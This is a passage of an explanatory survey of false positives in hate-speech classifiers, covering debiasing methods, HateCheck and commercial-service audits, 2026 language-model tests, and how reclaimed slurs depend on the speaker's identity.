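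The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the writer, but it doesn't show which labels are right. About 75% of the workers who gave their race were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, a classifier trained on judgements of the text alone will reproduce those judgements. Perspective, which Jigsaw trained on labels of this kind, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, while "I saw him yesterday" scored below 10%. Adding more tweets labelled the same way would not correct this error, because the new labels would repeat it.

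### Penalising the importance of group identifiers

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tried to train classifiers to rely less on identity terms. Later researchers cite the paper for the claim that classifiers produce many false positives because they ignore context. "Context" here means the other words in the same text. Kennedy and colleagues did not give their classifiers the previous comment or any information about the author or community, so their results don't show whether these would help.

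They used two collections. One had 24,353 training posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Of these, 2,027 were labelled hateful because they degraded people or called for violence. The other had 7,896 training sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, labelled under a similar definition. They chose 25 group identifiers, including "muslim", "women" and "black", from the most heavily weighted words in a simple classifier trained on the Gab posts.

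BERT has no single weight for each word, so finding out how much it relies on an identifier takes more work. Kennedy and colleagues used a method called sampling and occlusion, which has four steps:

1. Take a text that contains the identifier, and have a language model replace the nearby words with plausible alternatives.
2. Compute the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate".
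3. Blank out the identifier and compute this difference again.
4. Repeat with other sampled words and average the change.

In symbols, the importance of a word *w* is

φ(*w*) = E[ *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *w*) ],

where *s* is the difference in step 2, *x* is the text and E is the average over the sampled neighbours. The following invented figures illustrate the calculation for "Muslim" in "The council thanked Muslim volunteers".

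| Words around "Muslim" | *s* with the word | *s* with the word blanked out | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| thanked … volunteers | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| met … students | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| blamed … immigrants | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The average is 1.2, so "Muslim" raises the score by about the same amount whatever surrounds it. A simpler method, occlusion without sampling, would use only the first row.

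Kennedy and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss:

L = L′ + α Σ [φ(*w*)]².

L′ is the ordinary loss, the sum covers every listed identifier in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because φ is squared, the penalty applies whether an identifier raises or lowers the score. An identifier can still affect the score in particular combinations, as long as its average effect across different neighbouring words is close to zero. For comparison, Kennedy and colleagues also tried deleting the identifiers from every text, which removes those combinations too.

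The researchers tested the classifiers on held-out posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the identifiers. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so they counted every flagged article as a false positive. The table gives averages over ten training runs on the Gab posts.

| Classifier | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | False-positive rate on news articles |
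| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 69.9% | 66.8% | 22.2% |
| BERT, identifiers deleted | 67.6% | 60.1% | 10.2% |
| BERT, occlusion penalty (α = 0.1) | 60.6% | 69.7% | 10.6% |
| BERT, sampling-and-occlusion penalty (α = 0.1) | 70.2% | 69.0% | 16.8% |
| BERT, sampling-and-occlusion penalty (α = 1) | 64.3% | 69.4% | 9.9% |

Deleting the identifiers more than halved the false positives but reduced recall by almost seven points. The strong sampling-and-occlusion penalty reduced false positives as much without lowering recall, but it lowered precision by more than five points. The weak penalty preserved both precision and recall, but it improved results on the news articles by only slightly more than the standard deviation between runs. The classifiers trained on Stormfront started with a much lower false-positive rate, 7.7%. The strong penalty reduced it to 4.6%, a difference within the variation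 between runs.

Every article contained an identifier, and newspaper prose is unlike the posts the classifier was trained on, so the 22.2% is not an estimate for a live site.

Kennedy and colleagues also ranked words by their importance to the classifier before and after adding the penalty. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places and "poisoned" rose 357, and they interpreted these changes as a shift towards more general signs of hatred. But "stayed" rose 5,606 places and entered the top 20, so some of the new cues were probably accidental.

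### Attempts to repeat the result

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments, mostly with the original code. On the Gab data, the weak penalty reduced the false-positive rate on the news articles from 29.5% to 25.4%. The original experiments also showed a reduction, but this one was smaller than the variation between runs. On Stormfront, the rate rose from 8.1% to 9.1% with the strong penalty.

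Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tested the penalty on other collections in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, with mixed results. On English tweets about women, it raised the AUC on template sentences with identity terms from 71% to 78%, but on ordinary test tweets it lowered the F1 score for hateful tweets, which combines precision and recall, from 70% to 60%. When the list omitted relevant identity terms, the AUC was 69% and F1 was 44%. On a collection of tweets about many groups, the AUC on the template sentences instead fell from 69% to 56%, while F1 rose from 70% to 86%.

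Their own method does not need a list. BERT builds its representation of each word as a weighted mixture of all the words in the text, and the weights are called attention. Attanasio and colleagues measured how widely each word's attention was spread, using its entropy:

H<sub>i</sub> = −Σ a<sub>ij</sub> ln a<sub>ij</sub>, summed over all words *j*,

where a<sub>ij</sub> is the attention from word *i* to word *j*. The entropy is low if a word's representation draws on only one or two words and high if it draws on many. They changed the loss to reward high entropy, so that no word's representation would depend too much on the word itself. On the English tweets about women, this raised the AUC on the template sentences to 80% and left F1 at 71%.

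### Swapped words and edited examples

Other remedies use counterfactual examples, which are altered copies of training texts. There are two ways to make them, with different effects. A program can swap the identity term and keep the label, so that "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" are both labeled harmless. Or a person can edit a text just enough to reverse its label, for instance by turning a sexist tweet into a harmless one.

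Garg and colleagues added copies of the training texts with the identity terms swapped, but this had little effect, and "Some people are gay" still scored 0.82. Penalising the classifier for any difference between its scores for a text and its swapped copy worked much better, and the sentence and its swapped copy then both scored 0.14. They also tried replacing every listed identity term with the same placeholder. Both sentences then scored 0.61, so the classifier treated the two groups equally but wrongly flagged both sentences at a threshold of 0.5.

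The penalty on differences reduced recall for comments with identity terms. The classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. In 27 of the 83, the toxicity depended on which group the comment named. For example, "That's so gay" is a familiar insult but "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that must score them equally will get one wrong. The benefit also barely extended to identity terms outside the training list.

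In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT with and without edited examples. They tested both versions on tweets containing identity or gender terms and on the artificial sentences of HateCheck.

| Test | False-positive rate, without → with edited examples | Share of harmful texts missed, without → with edited examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
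| Hate speech, tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

In three of the four tests, training with edited examples improved recall but produced more false positives. One likely reason is that people often reverse a label by changing the identity term. If a sexist tweet and its harmless copy differ only in the word "women", the classifier learns that "women" is what makes a text sexist. False positives were generally highest when Sen and colleagues used only edits of this kind, and a mixture of edits reduced them. The exception was hate speech on HateCheck, where the classifier trained with edits correctly labelled sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless.

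### Filtering examples and correcting labels

A developer can also remove examples that encourage shortcuts, instead of adding new ones. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several methods on RoBERTa, a contextual encoder similar to BERT, using 86,000 tweets from the second dataset that Sap and colleagues had studied. One method keeps only the third of the training tweets that a classifier is least confident about during training, on the assumption that a telltale word makes the others easy to classify. This reduced the false-positive rate on tweets with ordinary identity terms from 10.2% to 6.3% without reducing accuracy. Training on a random third of the tweets reduced the rate only to 9.3%, so most of the reduction came from the choice of tweets.

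Filtering helped much less with swear words. RoBERTa flagged 64.7% of the harmless tweets that contained one, and still flagged 62.0% after filtering. Zhou and colleagues also trained RoBERTa alongside a simple model that saw only counts of swear words. The simple model was meant to learn whatever swear words alone could predict, leaving RoBERTa to learn the rest, and was discarded after training. This reduced the false-positive rate on tweets with swear words to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the false-positive rate on identity terms rose to 14.0%. Neither method lowered the 85.7% false-positive rate on tweets with slurs, though the test set contained very few harmless tweets of this kind. Zhou and colleagues did not report recall separately, so it is unknown how much of the lost accuracy came from missing harmful tweets.

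For African American English, correcting labels worked better than filtering. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to rewrite toxic-labelled tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. The false-positive rate on African American English fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, compared with 13.7% for the best filter, while F1 fell by less than one point.

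Zhou and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users. After relabelling, the figures were 10.6% and 6.9%. These results support Sap and colleagues' view that the labels are part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues warned against using the method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English and could introduce toxic language. They recommended recruiting annotators who speak the dialect.

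### Retests on newer models

Researchers have repeatedly confirmed that single words can distort a classifier's output, but claims that a particular remedy fixes this have held up less well. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, retested many of the remedies on BERT and RoBERTa and tried different prompts on small language models from the Llama and Qwen3 families. They used real comments that mention race, gender or religion but contain no slurs. None of the standard methods reduced bias on every measure.

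Swapping identity terms can improve one measure of bias while worsening another. When Wang and colleagues added swapped copies to BERT's training data, changing the race mentioned in a comment moved the score by an average of 0.5 percentage points, down from 3.2. But the gap they measured in false-positive rates between comments about Black and white people grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points. Rebalancing, which had appeared to have no drawbacks in 2017, reduced the false-positive gap between religions but widened the gaps for race and gender.

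Kennedy and colleagues' general approach did better. Wang and colleagues measured the importance of identity terms in several ways, penalised it, and chose the strength of the penalty by weighing accuracy against fairness. This consistently reduced differences between groups in the share of toxic comments missed, usually with little loss of accuracy. Its effect on differences in false positives was less consistent. These measures compare groups with one another, so they do not show whether fewer harmless comments were flagged overall.

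Prompted language models do not learn from a developer's labelled comments, but they can still react to identity terms. In Wang and colleagues' tests, changing the group mentioned in a comment shifted the score of Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, by an average of 2.4 to 3.3 points. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* found that language models also flagged many harmless uses of slurs. Telling Qwen3-4B to judge fairly reduced the gap in false-positive rates between religions from 21.1 to 4.7 points and raised its accuracy on those comments from 77.5% to 80.5%. But the gap in accuracy between religions widened from 17.4 to 19.3 points.

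## Measured false positives in test suites and audits

An overall false-positive rate does not show which harmless texts a classifier flags. A classifier that flags 5% of harmless comments may make occasional mistakes on all kinds of comments, or it may flag every comment that contains a reclaimed slur. To find out which, researchers test classifiers on sentences written to cover particular uses of language, or on labelled texts collected about particular groups.

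### Functional testing with HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied functional testing, a method from software engineering, to hate speech detection. Functional testers check a program without looking inside it. They specify what it should do with a certain kind of input, feed it examples and compare the output with the specification. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. They drew on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 campaigning and support organisations to list 59 things a detector should be able to do. They kept 29 that they could test with short English texts whose label nobody would seriously dispute. They left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and anything that depends on the preceding conversation.

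Eighteen of the 29 functions cover hateful text, and 11 cover harmless text that resembles it. Each harmless case is a hateful one with a small change, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". Most cases come from templates into which a program inserts the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and all others made from the same template. This left 3,728 cases, 1,165 of them harmless.

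Röttger and colleagues tested four systems in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were BERT classifiers, one trained on the tweets Davidson and colleagues gathered with Hatebase and the other on a larger set of tweets that Sap and colleagues also studied. The other two were Perspective's identity-attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation product. The table shows the share of harmless cases each system flagged.

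| Harmless use | Cases | BERT, Hatebase tweets | BERT, larger set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swearing at nobody | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral statement naming a group | 126 | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Positive statement naming a group | 189 | 78.3% | 47.1% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Homonym of a slur | 30 | 33.3% | 30.0% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Reclaimed slur | 81 | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
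| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 133 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 173 | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | 141 | 70.9% | 70.2% | 81.6% | 20.6% |
| Abuse of an individual, not as a group member | 65 | 72.3% | 44.6% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| All harmless cases | 1,165 | 64.0% | 51.5% | 51.8% | 13.4% |

The last row also includes abuse of objects and of unprotected groups, such as artists.

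These systems are now old, but their errors are still informative. The two BERT classifiers and Perspective could mostly tell harmless swearing from hateful swearing, yet they flagged most of the reclaimed slurs, negations and counterspeech. SiftNinja's low overall false-positive rate is misleading, because it caught only 9.0% of the hateful cases, and only 1.4% of those with swearing. It flagged 81.5% of reclaimed slurs but only 50.0% of the sentences that used a slur hatefully, which suggests it was mostly matching particular words.

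The training data also mattered. The BERT classifier trained on Hatebase tweets flagged every reclaimed use of "queer" and of the f-slur, but only about one in ten reclaimed uses of a variant of the n-slur and no reclaimed uses of the b-word, a slur for women. The other BERT classifier, which had the same architecture, flagged every reclaimed use of the n-slur variant. The Hatebase-trained classifier probably flagged so few uses of the n-slur variant and the b-word because Davidson and colleagues' annotators had often labelled tweets with those words as offensive rather than hateful, and Röttger and colleagues counted offensive tweets as non-hateful in training.

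*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs and homonyms, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

### Commercial services in 2024

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services on existing collections of labelled English text. They sent the services more than five million queries between March and August 2024. Half of each collection was hateful or toxic. Civil Comments, published by Jigsaw, contains fairly long comments, and HateXplain contains short posts with explicit language. The Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-generated statements about groups, mostly without slurs. The table gives the services' false-positive rates.

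| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | Social Bias Inference Corpus | ToxiGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

The choice of texts affected the false positive rate at least as much as the choice of service. Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen but more than 40% of those in HateXplain. Its low rate on ToxiGen is weak evidence of accuracy, because it also missed 75.4% of the hateful statements there. Google's service had the opposite problem on Civil Comments, where it missed only 1.8% of toxic comments but flagged more than half of the harmless ones. It was especially indiscriminate on ToxiGen's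 statements about Jewish people, flagging 385 of 400. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements.

A service may have a high false-positive rate for one group because the texts about that group are harder to judge or wrongly labelled, rather than because it reacts to the group's name. To test the effect of the name alone, Hartmann and colleagues replaced terms for dominant groups with terms for marginalised ones and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Substituting "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24, but terms for Latin American people often lowered them. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test. Amazon's showed the most, against Muslim and Jewish people, even though its false-positive rates were fairly low overall.

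The researchers also read 928 false positives from HateXplain and ToxiGen, along with estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. Descriptive statements accounted for 35% of Google's errors. Microsoft's most common error (27%) was a neutral sentence in which the identity term alone had raised the score. Slurs were the most common cause of Perspective's errors, at 23%. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of each service's errors. The researchers judged 13% of Perspective's false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful after all, so some of the rates in the table are too high. All the rates describe the services as they were in 2024.

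### Disagreement between systems

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences that a program assembled from parts. The systems were dedicated moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective. Each hostile sentence named one of 125 groups, said something hateful about it and in most cases added a threat or a call to action. The program put each group's name into the same 7,668 hostile sentences. The test set also included 318,750 positive sentences, such as "All [group] are great people", and 60,000 neutral ones.

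On the hostile sentences, average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. These scores are not directly comparable because the systems use different thresholds. Mistral's endpoint flags text that scores above 0.629, and OpenAI's appears to flag text that scores above about 0.40, so two systems can give different scores and still make the same decision.

Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, while Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. These averages do not measure how many sentences a system would flag, although Fasching and Lelkes describe them as false-positive rates. Some high scores are also defensible. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, and many operators would want to catch such praise. OpenAI's endpoint scored the same sentences at 0.03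 or less.

The systems also differed in how they scored sentences that praise a group but call it by a slur. When the slur was one for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and those of OpenAI's endpoint from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude's scores would suit an operator that bans slurs outright, while OpenAI's would suit one that looks only for hostility. The prompt asked the language models to rate each text for hate speech without defining the term, so each applied its own standard. Each model's standard was stable, giving much the same answers with ten different prompts.

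Models also disagree on sentences that contain no slur. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of someone who describes coming out to their parents as the hardest and most freeing thing they have ever done. The small models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged the statement, but Gemma-2-9B did not.

### Matched sentences in 2026

More recent language models do far better on HateCheck. In September 2026, Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four of them on the whole suite: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.953 and 0.966, compared with 0.69 calculated from Perspective's 2020 results. The suite has been public since 2020, so the models may have seen some of its sentences in training, which would inflate their scores.

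Accuracy this high can still hide differences between groups. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This looks like the old reaction to identity terms, but HateCheck does not contain the same harmless sentences for every group. Reclaimed slurs, for example, appear only for some of them. Wang and Song therefore also looked only at the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in with all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. For each group *g* they calculated the excess error:

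Δ<sub>g</sub> = (1/|T|) Σ<sub>t</sub> [ e<sub>tg</sub> − (1/6) Σ<sub>h≠g</sub> e<sub>th</sub> ].

Here T is the set of templates, and e<sub>tg</sub> is 1 if the model is wrong about template *t* when it names group *g*, and 0 otherwise. The second term is the share of the other six versions that the model gets wrong. The formula gives excess false positives on harmless templates and excess misses on hateful ones. The following invented example has four templates.

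| Template | Wrong about group *g*? | Other versions wrong | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 0 of 6 | 1 |
| B | Yes | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| C | No | 1 of 6 | −0.17 |
| D | No | 0 of 6 | 0 |

The average is 0.33, an excess of 33 percentage points. A template that the model misclassifies whichever group it names adds nothing to this excess, so a difficult sentence cannot create a gap between groups.

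With sentences matched in this way, GLM's excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, roughly half the unmatched gap. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, so the remaining gap could be negligible or about as large as before. Of the 13 harmless statements about Black people that GLM had flagged, eight contained reclaimed slurs. Those eight are real errors that affect Black speakers, but the model was reacting to the slur rather than to the mention of Black people. A developer who saw only the 10.4% figure might add more neutral sentences about Black people to the training data, as Dixon and colleagues did for other terms, and leave most of the problem unsolved.

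### Misses on statements about women

Differences in missed hate speech remained after matching. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax's gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful, with the explanation that it expressed personal dislike. It labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful, with the explanation that it targeted a group.

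Hy4's stated reasons differed in this way in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women, and DeepSeek's did in 9 of 16. These counts are weaker evidence than the labels, because a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and because Wang and Song identified the contrasts with automatic text patterns. Even if "women like you" is aimed at one person, the same would hold for "trans people like you", which the model treated differently.

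The problem was already present in 2020, when the BERT classifier trained on Hatebase tweets correctly classified 34.9% of the template sentences about women and about 70% of those about each other group. It also matters when interpreting false-positive rates, because a model that is less likely to detect hatred of women may also flag fewer harmless statements about them. GLM's false-positive rate for women was 1.2 points lower.

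To test whether the models just lacked a definition of hate speech, Wang and Song added HateCheck's, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, and reran the matched sentences.

| Model and group | Excess misses without definition | Excess misses with definition | 95% interval for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hy4, women | 8.3 points | 6.7 points | −3.7 to 0.5 |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 points | 2.6 points | −4.1 to 0.5 |
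| GLM, women | 1.6 points | 1.5 points | Not given |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 points | 6.7 points | 1.8 to 6.1 |

Although the definition explicitly mentions sex, it did not close the gap for women. The intervals include reductions of about four points, so a modest improvement is possible, but the test cannot confirm it. For immigrants, the definition made Hy4 worse. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 statements it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list.

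### Quoted speech and disputed labels

The models also made errors unrelated to any particular group. MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech in order to condemn it (15.6%), while Perspective flagged 84.4% of the same sentences in 2020. Some of MiniMax's explanations mentioned the quotation but still treated the derogatory words as objectionable. Across the suite, MiniMax reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of its mistakes, so an operator who reviewed only the uncertain cases would miss most of them.

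All four models were wrong on the same 26 cases, about ten times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Twenty-four of these were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck counts such sentences as non-hateful because they do not attack a protected group. Flagging them is a false positive for an operator that enforces that definition, but would be useful to one that wants to catch abuse in general.

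### From test sentences to live traffic

A false-positive rate from a test suite depends on how many sentences its designers wrote for each use. If *w*<sub>k</sub> is the share of harmless texts of kind *k* and *F*<sub>k</sub> is the rate at which a detector flags that kind, the overall rate is

F = Σ w<sub>k</sub> F<sub>k</sub>.

Perspective's rate on HateCheck was 51.8%. Suppose instead that 80% of the harmless texts were casual swearing, 15% neutral mentions of a group, 4% counterspeech with a quotation and 1% reclaimed slurs. With the same detector and the same error rate for each kind, the total would be

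0.80 × 2.0% + 0.15 × 15.9% + 0.04 × 84.4% + 0.01 × 71.6% ≈ 8.1%.

Real traffic would also contain many harmless posts with none of these features. Its share of hateful texts differs from HateCheck's 69% too, so precision measured on the suite does not apply to real traffic either.

Even the rate for one kind of text may not transfer, because it can depend on how the templates are worded. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier bias tests without changing their meaning. Across four language tasks, the changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. Test sentences are also unusually clear. Those in HateCheck average nine words, and its designers removed the cases on which annotators disagreed. Röttger and colleagues therefore warn that a good result on the suite shows only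 that a particular weakness is absent, not that the model is strong in general.

A test suite may even rank systems in the wrong order. On the English version of HateCheck, Tonneau and colleagues found that a prompted Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters had an average precision of 88.5%, compared with 82.2% for the best open-source trained classifier. On their random English tweets, the classifier scored higher, with 9.0% to Llama's 4.6%. Hate speech is rare in random tweets, which explains much of the fall in both scores but not the change in order. The size of the classifier's lead is uncertain because the tweets contained few hateful examples.

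Natural samples also reveal errors that nobody thought to write a test for. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), GPT-4o judged harmless comments from Civil Comments. It was more likely to flag those with an offensive term, but about half of its false positives contained none. A suite built around slurs and swear words would miss these errors. Tonneau and colleagues found another kind of error among the harmless tweets with the highest hate scores. Some of these tweets would have been hateful with a few letters changed, such as a complaint about emigration rather than immigrants. Real posts are also harder to label. On 300 posts containing slurs, most of them real, Chance and Chang found that agreement between automated systems and community annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement.

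A random sample contains few examples of rare uses. Only 31 of the 20,000 tweets that Tonneau and colleagues drew from Kenya were hateful. Such a sample gives a good estimate of how often a detector flags ordinary harmless posts, but it may contain hardly any reclaimed slurs or quoted insults. Researchers still have to write or search for examples of those to measure how often detectors get them wrong.

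## Reclaimed slurs and the identity of the speaker

The HateCheck results show that some detectors were still wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs in 2026. Whether a slur is reclaimed or hostile often depends on who is speaking, and the text may not include that information.

### Why the speaker matters

Suppose two gay friends, Al and Bob, are discussing a new colleague, and Al says, using the f-slur, that he is sure the man is gay. The example comes from the philosopher Claudia Bianchi, and Jusińska (2021) compares her account with a rival one in *Slur Reclamation*. On Bianchi's view, Al echoes how homophobic people use the word while making clear that he rejects their contempt, much as an ironic speaker repeats a remark to mock it. He still asserts that the colleague is gay, but not that gay people deserve scorn.

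If a straight colleague said the same sentence, it would probably be an insult. Even if he privately rejected the contempt as firmly as Al does, he would find it much harder to make this clear, and anyone who overheard him could reasonably take offence. Bianchi therefore treats membership of the targeted group as strong evidence, though not proof, that a use is not derogatory. In special circumstances, an outsider can also make a harmless intention clear.

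Robin Jeshion's *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020) distinguishes two main kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of a group use a slur to express pride in belonging to it and offer the word to everyone as a proper name for the group. Her standard example is "queer". In insular reclamation, which she illustrates with the n-slur, members use the slur among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression and do not offer it to outsiders. Outsiders can eventually use a word reclaimed through pride, so the writer's identity matters less for detection as the new meaning spreads. For a word reclaimed insularly, the writer's identity stays important however common the friendly use becomes.

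Neither process is quick. Jusińska recounts that activists handed out flyers headed "Queers Read This" at New York's 1990 Pride parade, but other people went on using "queer" as an insult. During such a period, a detector has to handle both meanings of the word.

### The same posts with different authors

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Rebecca Dorn and colleagues measured how much the author's identity changes the judgement of a post. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They then picked tweets that seemed to use a slur without contempt but that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, including one that wished for another "[slur] coworker". They filled each blank in turn with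 eight words, including "queer", the f-slur and the t-slur.

Six gender-queer annotators (a term that here covers trans and non-binary people) judged the texts, two to each text. They gave each text two labels, one assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets and one assuming the author did not. They judged 15.5% of the texts harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% when they assumed an outsider.

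Part of this gap follows from the definition of harm that the researchers supplied. It lists nine ways an outsider's post can be harmful, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority. Only two other criteria, causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, apply to everyone. The annotators still labeled some in-group authors' posts harmful. They were more likely to do so if the author applied the slur to someone else, and never did so if the author was recalling a time someone used it.

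A system that sees only the text must give both versions the same score. The best it can do is to estimate how often the text is harmful across everyone who might have written it. If *q* is the share of those writers who belong to the group, and the text is typical of this collection, the estimate is

*h* = 0.155*q* + 0.824(1 − *q*).

When 30% of the writers are in-group, *h* is 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags every copy of the text, and 38% of its flags are wrong. When 70% are in-group, *h* is 0.36, so the system flags no copies and misses all the harmful ones. Better training cannot remove these errors unless the text contains some clue about who wrote it.

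Dorn and colleagues then gave the texts to three older language models: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 (13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). A basic prompt contained the definition of harm and the post. A fuller prompt also stated whether the author was in-group and included four worked examples with explanations. The table shows results for posts by in-group authors. The false-positive rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that 15.5% of the texts were harmful.

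| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, basic | 18% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5, identity and examples | 31% | 90% | 37% |
| LLaMA 2, basic | 19% | 90% | 70% |
| LLaMA 2, identity and examples | 40% | 78% | 21% |
| Mistral, basic | 24% | 65% | 38% |
| Mistral, identity and examples | 32% | 28% | 11% |

These rates would be lower on an ordinary sample of reclaimed slurs, since every template came from a tweet that one classifier had already misclassified. The fuller prompt improved the results a lot, though part of Mistral's improvement came from flagging much less text of every kind.

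Stating the author's identity without the examples helped in-group authors less. LLaMA 2's precision on their posts went from 19% to 18%. But when the prompt said that the author was an outsider, the share of harmful posts caught rose from 54% to 80% for LLaMA 2 and from 64% to 80% for GPT-3.5.

The models' scores also depended on the particular slur much more than the annotators' labels did. With the basic prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels.

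In 464 of the texts, the wording itself shows that the author is in-group, for instance by saying "some of us". Precision was lowest on these texts, between 4% and 19%, and Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models failed to use the clue. However, the published recall values all correspond to whole numbers out of 15, which implies that only 15 of the 464 texts were harmful, and precision is bound to be low when harmful texts are so rare. The same figures imply that GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt flagged roughly 60% of the harmless texts in this subset, compared with about 80% for in-group authors overall. The model may therefore have made some use of the clue, although 60% is still a very high rate.

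### Queer slang beyond slurs

False positives also affect in-group vocabulary that was never abusive. The finished version of SLAyiNG, Veloso and colleagues' dataset of queer slang, contains 3,405 examples that annotators judged harmless. The sources for the original list of terms described only about 15% of them as slurs or potentially offensive.

Veloso and colleagues ran two older classifiers on the examples at a threshold of 0.5. A fast classifier used to filter Dolma, a corpus of language-model training text, flagged 7.81%, or about 266 examples. HateBERT, a contextual encoder trained on the ToxiGen statements, flagged 31.16%, or about 1,061. Because every example is harmless, these are false-positive rates. They don't show that the Dolma classifier is better, since recall can't be measured without harmful texts.

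Both classifiers gave their highest scores to reclaimed slurs, but some other terms scored just as high, including "throw shade" and "drag family". These expressions come from drag culture and have a history in African American and Latino communities. Veloso and colleagues suspect that some terms of praise scored high because the classifiers were responding to the offensive words they derive from. Handling reclaimed slurs perfectly would therefore still leave some of these errors.

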